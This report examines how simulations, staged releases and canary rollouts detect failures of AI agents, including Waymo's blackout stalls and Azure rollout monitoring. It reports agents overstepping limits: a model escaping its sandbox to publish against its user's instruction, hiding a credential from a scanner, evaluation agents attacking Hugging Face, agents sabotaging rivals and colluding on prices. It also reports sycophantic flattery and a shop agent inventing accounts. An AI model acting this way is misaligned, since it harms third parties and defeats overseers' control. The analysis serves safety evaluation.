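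The version without messages is hard to interpret because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but doesn't report the gap between price and cost, which is the important measure, or how many times it ran the game. Fish and colleagues provide better evidence that high prices can arise without an agreement. Finding out whether such prices last in real markets requires observed prices, such as those of German petrol stations.

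A small release would probably miss this failure because it occurs only when several sellers in the same market use the agent. Suppose 5% of sellers, chosen at random, receive a pricing agent and each market has three sellers. All three would have the agent in only one market in 8,000, and at least two would have it in about one in 140. An agreement by round three suggests that collusion can form quickly where agents change prices every hour, although the previous examples presented it as slow to build. In those markets, a trial's chance of catching collusion may depend more on the share of sellers with the agent than on the trial's length.

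### Agents that get in each other's way

Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting orders. It asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, giving the agents four hours each time. Copies of every model treated the others' changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

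Each agent was following an order it could have completed alone, so the failure can occur only when at least two agents work on the same project. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, so live use had already produced something like this conflict. The simulation repeated it hundreds of times and compared models. The company quotes the agents' written reasoning to explain the sabotage, but Reid and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect the process that produced an action. The counts of lockouts and truces are therefore firmer evidence than the agents' stated motives.

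Another of Anthropic's experiments compared groups of agents with a single agent. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the groups' failures.

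The company's agents also caused a version of the density-dependent daily-allowance problem described earlier. They shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. Some wrote small programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### How the size of the population changes the result

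Most of these populations are tiny compared with a real market, so a tester needs to know whether a result from 50 agents would hold for 50,000. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most direct answers. It simulates financial markets with 100 to 2,000 agents, which exchange messages over a social network and trade for 30 simulated days. Some agents are harmful, and in the main scenario they run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at an inflated price. A run counts as a collapse only if the harmful information spreads widely and the market also suffers a severe price distortion or a severe liquidity shortage, in which traders struggle to buy or sell.

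The market rarely collapsed when few agents were harmful, but collapse became much more likely as their share rose over a narrow range. With 100 agents in the market, half the runs collapsed when about 4.7% of agents, or roughly five, were harmful. With 2,000 agents, half collapsed at 2.2%, or 44 agents. A small simulation can therefore understate the danger from a given share of harmful agents. It can also overstate the danger from a given number, because five harmful agents did less damage in larger markets.

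A developer has to decide which of these quantities will stay constant after release. The share is the right one to use if a bad update affects every agent from one supplier, and the number is right if a criminal group can afford to run only 50 agents. Either way, a release to 1% of a market of 2,000 would contain 20 new agents. Even if all of them were harmful, that is fewer than half the 44 that give an even chance of collapse.

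Zhang and colleagues fit a curve in which the critical share falls in proportion to N^(−0.222), where N is the number of agents. At a million agents, the curve gives a critical share of about 0.55%, or 5,500 agents, but there is no evidence that it holds so far beyond the tested range. The trend was the same with agents that followed fixed rules, with a hybrid design and with five alternative language models, so it may come more from the network and the market than from anything particular to language models. Letting messages reach more agents lowered the critical share, but making agents more inclined to follow others barely changed it. The result also depends on the type of manipulation, since two of three other schemes produced a similar sharp rise but the third never caused a collapse within the range tested.

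Group size also matters in other studies, but the patterns differ. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), tests with 20 to 500 agents suggest that larger groups are at least as likely as groups of 50 to be pulled towards a bad majority opinion. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that behaviour changes unevenly with group size and becomes predictable above a certain size. Flint and colleagues find that the critical share in the word game can rise or fall as the population grows, but eventually settles.

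A developer could reasonably double the simulated population until the result stops changing. This would work for the word game, but it might not work for a market like that of Zhang and colleagues, where the critical share was lower at 2,000 agents than at 100 and the fitted curve keeps falling. The developer would then have to simulate close to the real number of agents or accept a forecast based on the curve.

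### The Bank of England's work on herding

Financial regulators have reason to simulate agents before many firms use them. In April 2026, the news outlet CNA reported on a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. The Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations to study the risks of AI to the financial system, and working with foreign counterparts on how agents might affect trading. Breeden said testing would focus on herding, in which many traders sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. CNA reported the plan but no results, so this isn't yet evidence that simulation detects herding.

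Simulation was a sensible choice because herding in a crisis depends on how widely agents are used and needs a rare trigger, and a partial release is worst at finding these two kinds of failure. Earlier that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a systemic risk. A live trial at that point would have had few agents to observe and might have had to wait years for a crash.

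The hard part of such a simulation is deciding how similar to make the agents. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents working on one project gave a branch of their code the same name, but it expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and use different models. Simulated traders as similar as those 30 agents will probably herd, while independent ones may never do so. The earlier evidence on correlated errors suggests that real agents fall between these extremes, so the Bank would learn more from varying the similarity across runs than from choosing one value.

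### Why simulated results may not carry over

Reid and colleagues list several simplifications that make simulations affordable but can hide failures. The studies above contain examples of each.

| Simplification | Example | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Few tools | Agents in the market of Bansal and colleagues have five actions, and none of them is a refund or a review | Mistakes in choosing among many tools, and whether refunds or bad reviews would correct poor purchases |
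| Toy tasks | The agents of Ashery and colleagues choose letters | Whether agents would give up a convention so easily if the change had serious consequences |
| Short runs | Anthropic stopped its conflict experiment after four hours | How agents adapt to each other over weeks |
| Simplified inputs | Each simulated restaurant has a tidy list of dishes, prices and amenities | Errors caused by missing, outdated or contradictory information |
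| Poor calibration | Zhang and colleagues chose the levels at which a disturbance counts as a collapse, and say that these are not regulatory thresholds | The share of harmful agents at which a real market would fail |

Calibration means setting a simulation's parameters to match the conditions in which the agents will work. It is probably the hardest of these problems to fix with more money. A developer can pay for longer runs and more tools, but a trading firm may have no records of how its market behaves when a third of the traders are agents, because this has never happened.

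These simplifications can also exaggerate a failure. Shopping agents might recover from bad choices if customers could return the food, and identical copies of one model may start acting alike more readily than a mixed population would. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) goes further and calls social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology", citing assessments that found inconsistent and biased behaviour. Its alternative is a simple model whose rules can all be inspected. The objection is strongest when a language model stands in for a person, such as a customer deciding whether to complain, and weaker when the agents themselves are being tested. Ashery and colleagues, for instance, say they do not treat their agents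 as substitutes for people. Any inconsistency in those agents is therefore something a developer needs to know about.

Sensitivity to wording is easier to check. Reid and colleagues suggest rephrasing the agents' instructions without changing their meaning and rerunning the simulation. The pricing results of Fish and colleagues show why this matters. If one wording leads to high prices and an equivalent one does not, the developer should report the range of results as well as the average, since users will write their own instructions.

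### What could justify a safety factor

Reid and colleagues propose multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor. This is a sensible reminder to be cautious, but it leaves open how to choose the factor.

Developers could estimate how far simulated failure rates differ from real ones by using records of past systems that they both simulated and released. For each system, they would divide the real failure rate by the simulated rate. If these ratios were 0.8, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 7, multiplying the simulated rates by seven would have given figures at least as high as the real rates for all six systems, but it might not for the next one. If the new system is comparable to the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of seven, so it has a one in seven chance of being the highest. With k past systems, the chance is 1/(k + 1), so a developer would need 19 past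 systems to reduce it to 5%.

Few developers are likely to have 19 comparable cases, because agents came into use so recently. A developer would also need real failure rates from releases at the density it cares about. For density-dependent failures, it could get those rates only after earlier systems had reached full release.

Multiplying a small simulation's failure rate by a constant is a poor way to predict systemic failures in a larger system. Suppose a market collapses in 1% of simulated runs with 100 agents but in 60% of cases with 2,000, because the larger market has passed its critical point. The right factor would be 60. If the small simulation had collapsed in 20% of runs, the same factor would predict a failure rate of 1,200%. Multiplication is reasonable only when failures stay rare and the real system differs from the simulated one only in degree.

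The factor also cannot raise a simulated rate of zero, which matters most when the simulation makes the failure impossible. In the market of Bansal and colleagues, for example, businesses did not learn from earlier sales, so they could never start competing on speed instead of quality. The remedy is to rerun the simulation with businesses that learn, or to observe real businesses in a pilot.

### When a test reaches the outside world

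All of this depends on the simulation harming nobody outside it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

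The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The leak turned the evaluation into an unplanned live trial. It revealed a systemic failure, since hundreds of agents meant to work separately had acted together, but it also harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. A well-run pilot limits what the agents can reach and has someone ready to stop them. Here the limits failed, and OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

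## Small live trials and phased releases of AI agents

Developers have also put agents into real use with limits on whom they could deal with and what they could spend. These releases are weak evidence about systemic failures, because none of the six in the table was mainly intended to find them. They do show what a small live test can detect and what it misses. One of the six, the social network Moltbook, opened without any stages and is included for contrast.

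| Case | Size and limits | Main purpose | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, 2025 | One office shop with one agent, later shops in three cities with three agents | To learn whether an agent can run a small business | A simulated vending business |
| Project Deal, December 2025 | 69 employees with $100 each, for one week | To learn whether agents can trade for people, and whether better models get better deals | No earlier simulation reported, but three parallel markets without real exchanges |
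| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A small number of users, then everyone within about a day | To improve a chatbot | Offline tests and expert testers |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Monitored use inside the company | To use the model on long tasks | Evaluations designed for earlier models |
| Moltbook, January 2026 | 46,690 active agents in 12 days, with many different owners | To run a social network for agents | None known |
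| Waymo, up to December 2025 | More than 2,500 robotaxis in five US areas | To run a taxi service | Years of gradual expansion; no simulation of a citywide power cut reported |

### A shop run by one agent, then by three

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, began with a single agent running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were all Anthropic staff. The trial was still partly simulated, since the agent's emails never left the experiment and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs had already tested language models in Vending-Bench, a simulation of the same kind of business, and the two companies wanted to see how those results carried over to a real shop.

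The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who pressed for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. One afternoon it invented an employee of Andon Labs, and the next morning it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. These were all faults in one agent. Anthropic warned that such episodes could cascade if many businesses used agents based on similar models, but a trial with one shop could not test this.

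The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools, and expanded to New York and London. It also added two agents to work with the shopkeeper, one that designed merchandise and a "CEO" that set targets and ruled on financial requests. The agents could not make purchases without a human. Weeks with losses became rare. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up and reports no unchanged shop for comparison. Part of the improvement also came from staff growing tired of pressing the shopkeeper for discounts.

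The CEO agent was supposed to curb the shopkeeper agent's generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents sharing an underlying model, and therefore many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract locking in a price for onions in January, both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Because both had missed the law, the second agent failed to provide the safeguard it was meant to.

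Some nights the shopkeeper and the CEO drifted from business into long, ecstatic exchanges about "eternal transcendence", an odd behaviour that did need two agents. Anthropic notes that this resembles a pattern it had already described in its safety report on Claude 4, so the live trial was not the first to find it. The trial could not have revealed a price war or collusion, because each shop served its own office and had no rival agent.

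### A market with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial that came closer to the conditions for a systemic failure, because every buyer and seller used an agent. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees let agents trade their belongings. Each agent's instructions came from a short interview, and after that nobody could intervene. The agents had more than 500 items to trade and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

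Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. The other three were in effect simulations using real people's goods and preferences. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

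These gains would mostly disappear if everybody upgraded. If the effects of better buyers and better sellers simply add up, moving the whole market from Haiku to Opus would raise prices by only 23 cents, because better buyers would cancel out most of what better sellers gained. A small release of a better negotiating agent would therefore show a benefit that shrinks as the release grows. The energy example has the same gap between direct and indirect effects, but here the gap comes from bargaining between individuals. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. That benefit might shrink as well, because some of those may be deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made.

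The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people chose at random, a split at least this favourable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time. A company that judged a staged rollout by customer satisfaction could have missed the disadvantage.

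Anthropic reports no collusion or manipulation among the agents, but says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Colleagues were selling one-off second-hand goods for a week, which gave sellers little reason to coordinate prices and little time to learn how. A small, friendly market in which agents do all the trading is useful for checking that they can make deals at all, but it is much weaker evidence about a market in which firms profit from exploiting each other's agents.

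### When a live comparison measures the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI relied too heavily on users' approval when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and launched the update.

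The live comparison used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. One change in the update had also trained the model on such ratings. A model that learns to please its users will tend to score well on their ratings whether or not it helps them, so the test probably shared a bias with the training. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without removing that bias. OpenAI found that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately. It suspects that together they caused the problem by weakening the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

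OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The release was staged, but the last stage came so quickly that most of the monitoring happened after everyone had the update.

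Sycophancy was a defect shared by every copy rather than a failure caused by copies interacting, so a tester could have found it by showing one copy a bad plan and asking for an opinion. Staged rollout should have worked well here, because the number of faulty answers from a shared defect grows in proportion to the number of users. However, nobody was counting the many faulty answers that the rollout produced.

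Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the live comparison looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. The volunteers might still like being flattered, so this early phase would help only if OpenAI asked them for more than a rating.

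### A pause inside the company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release that caught problems earlier. The model could work on one task for very long periods, and OpenAI had credited it with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tested the model with evaluations it had designed for models that work over shorter periods, then began limited, monitored use inside the company.

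Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their technical sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user told it to post results only on an internal channel, while the task instructions called for publishing them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published them publicly. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that an automated scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look harmless on its own, so controls that checked one action at a time did not stop the sequence.

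OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. To check the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of reconstructed situations where the model had misbehaved. The model could act differently the second time, so this was closer to simulation than to replay. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

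This is fairly good evidence for combining the two methods, because live use supplied cases that nobody had thought of and OpenAI then tested its fixes on them under artificial conditions. But the account comes from the developer, omits the numbers of users and sessions, and covers the behavior of only one model at a time. OpenAI published it on the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to agents in one of its own evaluations, so watching one group of agents closely had not made the company's other tests safe.

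The incident with the public website also shows how little a pause can undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used the technique, and several later record-setting entries to the same public contest cited it. One of these entries came from an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 that another company was testing. The agent had found the post and adopted the method. This method was useful, but a harmful one could have passed between companies in the same way, and neither developer would have seen the whole path in its own logs.

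### Moltbook, a release without stages

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people can only watch, opened in late January 2026. Many people owned the agents and gave them their own instructions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 46,690 active agents, 369,209 posts and about 3 million comments in the first 12 days. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 44,411 posts and 12,209 sub-communities from before 1 February, so the network was already large within its first week.

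That let researchers observe a far larger population of agents than any company pilot had included. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of nine days of activity by 27,269 agents, found that 28.7% of the content touched on safety. Among attempted attacks, 31.9% used social engineering (persuading or deceiving the target) and only 3.7% used prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an agent reads). A developer who had tested agents only against prompt injection would therefore not have prepared them for the more common attack. Hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones.

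But engagement is a poor measure of harm. An agent that replies to a hostile post may be obeying it, arguing with it or making fun of it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what the agents did afterwards on their owners' computers, which a public website does not record. Moltbook had the density that staged trials lack, but it had no control group of similar agents outside the network and no smaller stage to show whether hostile posts spread less when fewer agents were present. It also had no limits that would have contained a serious failure.

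### A power cut that affected hundreds of robotaxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, expanded much more cautiously. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes its slow growth from a Google project that began in 2009 to a fleet of more than 2,500 vehicles. The vehicles are software agents acting in the world, though not chatbots with tools, and they produced the clearest example here of a failure triggered by a rare event.

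On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that requests for confirmation spiked, and that the backlog delayed replies and added to congestion.

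Waymo (2026) reported in a later filing to the state regulator that some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but that its vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests began to rise far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help, though the vehicle eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

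City officials described more serious consequences. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve stalled vehicles in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles hindered the emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. SFCTA also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than vehicles, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. The phone line for emergency crews was also overloaded. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called it 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

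Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. An example with invented figures shows how a system that had worked for years could fail within an hour. Suppose the remote team can answer 10 requests a minute, and each vehicle makes one request per 500 minutes of driving on a normal day, but one per 50 minutes in a blackout. The team can then support 5,000 vehicles on a normal day and 500 in a blackout. An outage that affects 400 vehicles causes almost no waiting. If it affects 800, requests pile up until only about 500 vehicles are moving at any moment, while the other 300 stand still, each waiting about half an hour for an answer.

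The failure therefore needed both a rare trigger and enough vehicles. Waymo had encountered the trigger before, but too few vehicles were affected to fill the queue. The pilot lengths calculated in an earlier section are based on how long a developer must wait for one event. Even those are too optimistic here, because an outage at an early stage would have shown the safeguard working. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the vehicles' own software had failed. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing them in a particular order. That is difficult when remote staff handle each vehicle separately.

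A single vehicle tested at a junction with its traffic lights out would probably have passed. A simulation of the whole fleet could have revealed the backlog of requests, but only if its builders had included the remote workers and a limit on how many requests they could answer. Both would have been easy to model once somebody had thought of them. Waymo did not mention such a simulation in its first account of the outage.

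Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that vehicles in a marked region no longer need to ask for help at dark traffic lights. Waymo argued in its filing that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules to address. Koopman disagreed in *Cyprus Mail*, saying regulators should now ask for proof that the fleet could cope with an earthquake. He has the better case, because an earthquake could set off many kinds of request at once and the new measures mainly remove one kind.

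Later events support his caution. Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. In August the state's utilities regulator approved Waymo's next expansion (CPUC, 2026), which covers 18 counties, according to Electrek (2026). In November the state ordered the company's vehicles off California freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) connects the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A fix for traffic lights that go dark in a blackout would not necessarily help with crowds or roadworks.

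### What supervision can hide

Waymo's confirmation requests were a form of human supervision that worked until too many vehicles needed it at once. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure. But people usually watch agents more closely in the early stages than they will watch the finished system, and staff who step in can hide a failure that returns when they leave. For example, a record of completed contracts would not include the illegal onion contract, because a member of staff happened to step in.

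Developers can partly correct for this by counting each intervention as a failure. But an employee who rewords an ambiguous request before passing it on may not think of that as an intervention, and so not record it. Even a complete record would understate the danger of cascades, because the failures that people catch don't go on to cause others.

A developer can also withdraw supervision in steps. Suppose everyone in a pilot uses the new agent, and each failure would cause three others if nobody stepped in. If supervisors catch 90% of failures before they spread, each missed failure leads to an average of 0.3 more missed failures, and the average cascade contains about 1.4. At 80% the average is 2.5, and at 70% it is 10. Below two thirds, a cascade can spread through the whole pilot. A developer who moved from 90% to 80% would see the cascades grow and could stop there. A developer who removed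 all supervision at once after a successful pilot would have no such warning.

Withdrawing supervision this way is slow, because each step has to last long enough for failures to develop, and it deliberately exposes people to more failures. Project Deal could run without supervision from the start because little was at stake, but even so, Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents that way in the real world. A hospital or an energy supplier would probably have to keep some supervision permanently, but it could remove checks from a random selection of low-risk tasks and compare the results with those of low-risk tasks that were still checked.

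If people still supervise the agents, the developer also has to test whether they can keep up. OpenAI's new monitor pauses a session until its user has looked at it. This works for a few sessions, but thousands could be left waiting if one event set off the monitor everywhere. A pilot can check for this by giving each supervisor more agents at every stage and by creating a sudden burst of requests. The important figure is the number of agents per supervisor. Waymo declined to disclose its equivalent, the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, at the March hearing, according to SFCTA.

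## Software rollouts: what tests and canary releases caught and missed

Companies that run large online services released software in stages long before AI agents came into use. Some have published how many faults they caught this way, and their outage reports explain how others got through. Most of these faults were shared defects, so a good record of catching them is only weak evidence that staged rollout would catch a failure that occurs only with many agents.

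### A canary release, step by step

The operator first chooses which users or requests get the new version. Google advises sending it enough traffic to cover the normal variety of requests, which takes less traffic if the requests are similar. It also advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements.

In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley, engineers at the navigation company Waze and at Google, recommend comparing the canary with a control group of newly started servers running the old version. The control group should match the canary in size, starting time and traffic, so that only the version differs. Servers that were already running the old version have had time to fill their caches, so a newly started server may look slower than they do even if it runs the same program.

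The operator also has to decide what to measure. Google recommends choosing a few metrics, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming anyone and so cause false alarms. Engineers who see too many of these may start to ignore the canary.

Operators need separate figures for the canary and the control. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by just one percentage point (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). Someone who saw only the overall rate might mistake that rise for a network problem, whereas separate graphs would show a 20% error rate in the canary and almost no errors in the control.

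The same arithmetic gives the number of failures the canary prevents. If engineers take half an hour to notice the fault and roll back, 5,000 requests fail during the canary, compared with 100,000 during an immediate full release. A service that promises 99.9% success over a 30-day month is allowed 720,000 failures at this traffic level. The canary uses 0.7% of that allowance and the full release about 14%.

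This calculation works for faults that affect each request independently. Full release then causes 20 times as many failures as a 5% canary. If a failure occurred only when two new agents met at random, full release would cause 400 times as many failures as the canary.

The canary then has to run long enough. Davidovich and Chamley advise collecting at least 50 measurements of each metric per run. If the monitoring system records one a minute, a run takes 50 minutes, and several runs take several hours. Some metrics don't suit a short canary. Google describes a 30-minute canary that the operator judges by the number of errors in the past hour. That number would include errors from an unrelated fault just before the canary started, so the operator might stop a sound release. The canary should also cover a busy period.

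When the test period ends, the operator compares the two groups and then continues, stops or rolls back. Google suggests several stages. A very small first stage can catch crashes and failed requests, and larger stages can use metrics that need more data. Software can make the decision, but in the process Davidovich and Chamley describe, Waze still had a person check the result before full release.

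They also suggest testing the canary process itself, by checking that it rejects a version engineers have deliberately broken and passes a release identical to the one already running. This check would be useful for agents too. OpenAI could have added a deliberately flattering model to its live comparison of GPT-4o. If that model had scored well, the company would have known that its ratings could not detect sycophancy.

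### What Microsoft's monitoring caught

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors rollouts in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which had more than 300 a day at the time. With so many changes under way, an alarm is of little use unless it identifies which one caused the problem.

For each update, Gandalf counts the machines that developed a given fault after receiving the update (P) and those that had the same fault in the 72 hours before (B). It repeats the count over several periods, from the first hour after the update to the whole time since. Each period in which P exceeds B adds log((P − B + 1)/(B + 1)) to the update's score, with the first hour weighted most. If 30 machines have the fault afterwards, the result is zero when 15 had it before and log 31 when none did. Gandalf also checks whether the fault is concentrated where the update has been deployed.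 A classifier trained on earlier cases then decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout.

In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in updates to Azure's data plane, the software on the machines that run customers' programs. Li and colleagues describe the period as eight months, but the dates they give run from January to November. Of Gandalf's alarms, 92.4% were correct.

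They also report 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Recall normally means the share of all real faults that a test catches, which nobody can calculate without a complete list of faults. Their figure would not fall if a missed fault caused only minor trouble, or if engineers blamed an outage on something else, which could easily happen with a failure that builds up over months.

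In the control plane, the services that create and manage customers' machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 regional rollouts. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but if each alarm stands for one faulty rollout, Gandalf caught 37 and missed two, and the usual formula gives 37/39, or 94.9%. The 99.8% figure seems to be the share of approved rollouts that were sound.

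Staging limited the damage from the faults that Gandalf did find. Gandalf blocked 99.2% of the suspicious data-plane rollouts in the test, canary and pilot stages, and the rest early in the main release. It stopped one control-plane service's release late, in a region in the south of France, where the new version exposed a fault in a different component. Only three customer subscriptions were affected.

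Some faults took much longer to appear. In one case, Gandalf detected a fault more than 32 hours after release, without any sudden rise in failures. Such delayed faults usually appear only after a particular user action, such as opening a certain folder. In another case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after a network update because the installer had missed one version of the hardware. Gandalf's quick analysis, which covers the hour before and after each update, would have missed both faults, but Gandalf also runs a slower analysis that covers 30 days.

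In another case, an update to the service that handles requests for computing resources caused failures in a separate service, the Fabric Controller. Gandalf stopped the rollout at the canary stage, but the release team thought the failures were unrelated to its update and asked to override the stop. When the same failures appeared at the pilot stage, the team investigated and found that its update had caused them. Engineers monitoring only the updated service might have missed the problem. Similarly, someone testing a buying agent would need data from the sellers it deals with, which often belong to other companies.

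### Weaker results with fewer places to compare

*Aegis*, by Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, describes a later Microsoft system that looks for such effects across the whole control plane. Its precision and recall were both about 80% on rollouts from January to March 2022. The test covered three components, with more than 60 versions and more than 700 separate installations. Yan and colleagues decline to compare these figures with Gandalf's because Gandalf monitored each control-plane component separately. The lower figures are therefore not evidence that Microsoft's monitoring got worse.

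The faults that Aegis missed all showed up in a signal it wasn't monitoring in the test. Yan and colleagues say recall would otherwise have been perfect. This may be true, but an operator has to choose which signals to monitor before knowing what the next fault will look like.

Aegis also had less data to work with. Many control-plane updates go to a whole region or zone at once, and Azure had only about 50 public regions with three zones each. A data-plane update can go to millions of machines, which allows far more comparisons. Developers of agents face a similar problem when they release to whole towns to keep the control group separate.

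After catching a fault, Aegis estimates how much harm the fault would have done elsewhere. In January 2022, an update was missing a file, and the failure rate for creating groups of virtual machines rose 148-fold in the first region. Aegis forecast a rise of between 158- and 169-fold in the remaining regions. The forecast assumes that other regions would react much like the first, which is reasonable for a missing file because it breaks each region separately. The assumption would be wrong for a density-dependent failure, in which the harm to one region could depend on how many others already had the update.

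Even a careful staged rollout may move too fast to catch a fault that takes days to appear. Yan and colleagues give the example of a fix that goes to 46 regions in five batches, with six to eight hours between batches. Ignoring installation time, the last batch starts 24 to 32 hours after the first. A fault that takes longer than 32 hours to appear, like the one Li and colleagues describe, would already be in every region by the time it appeared.

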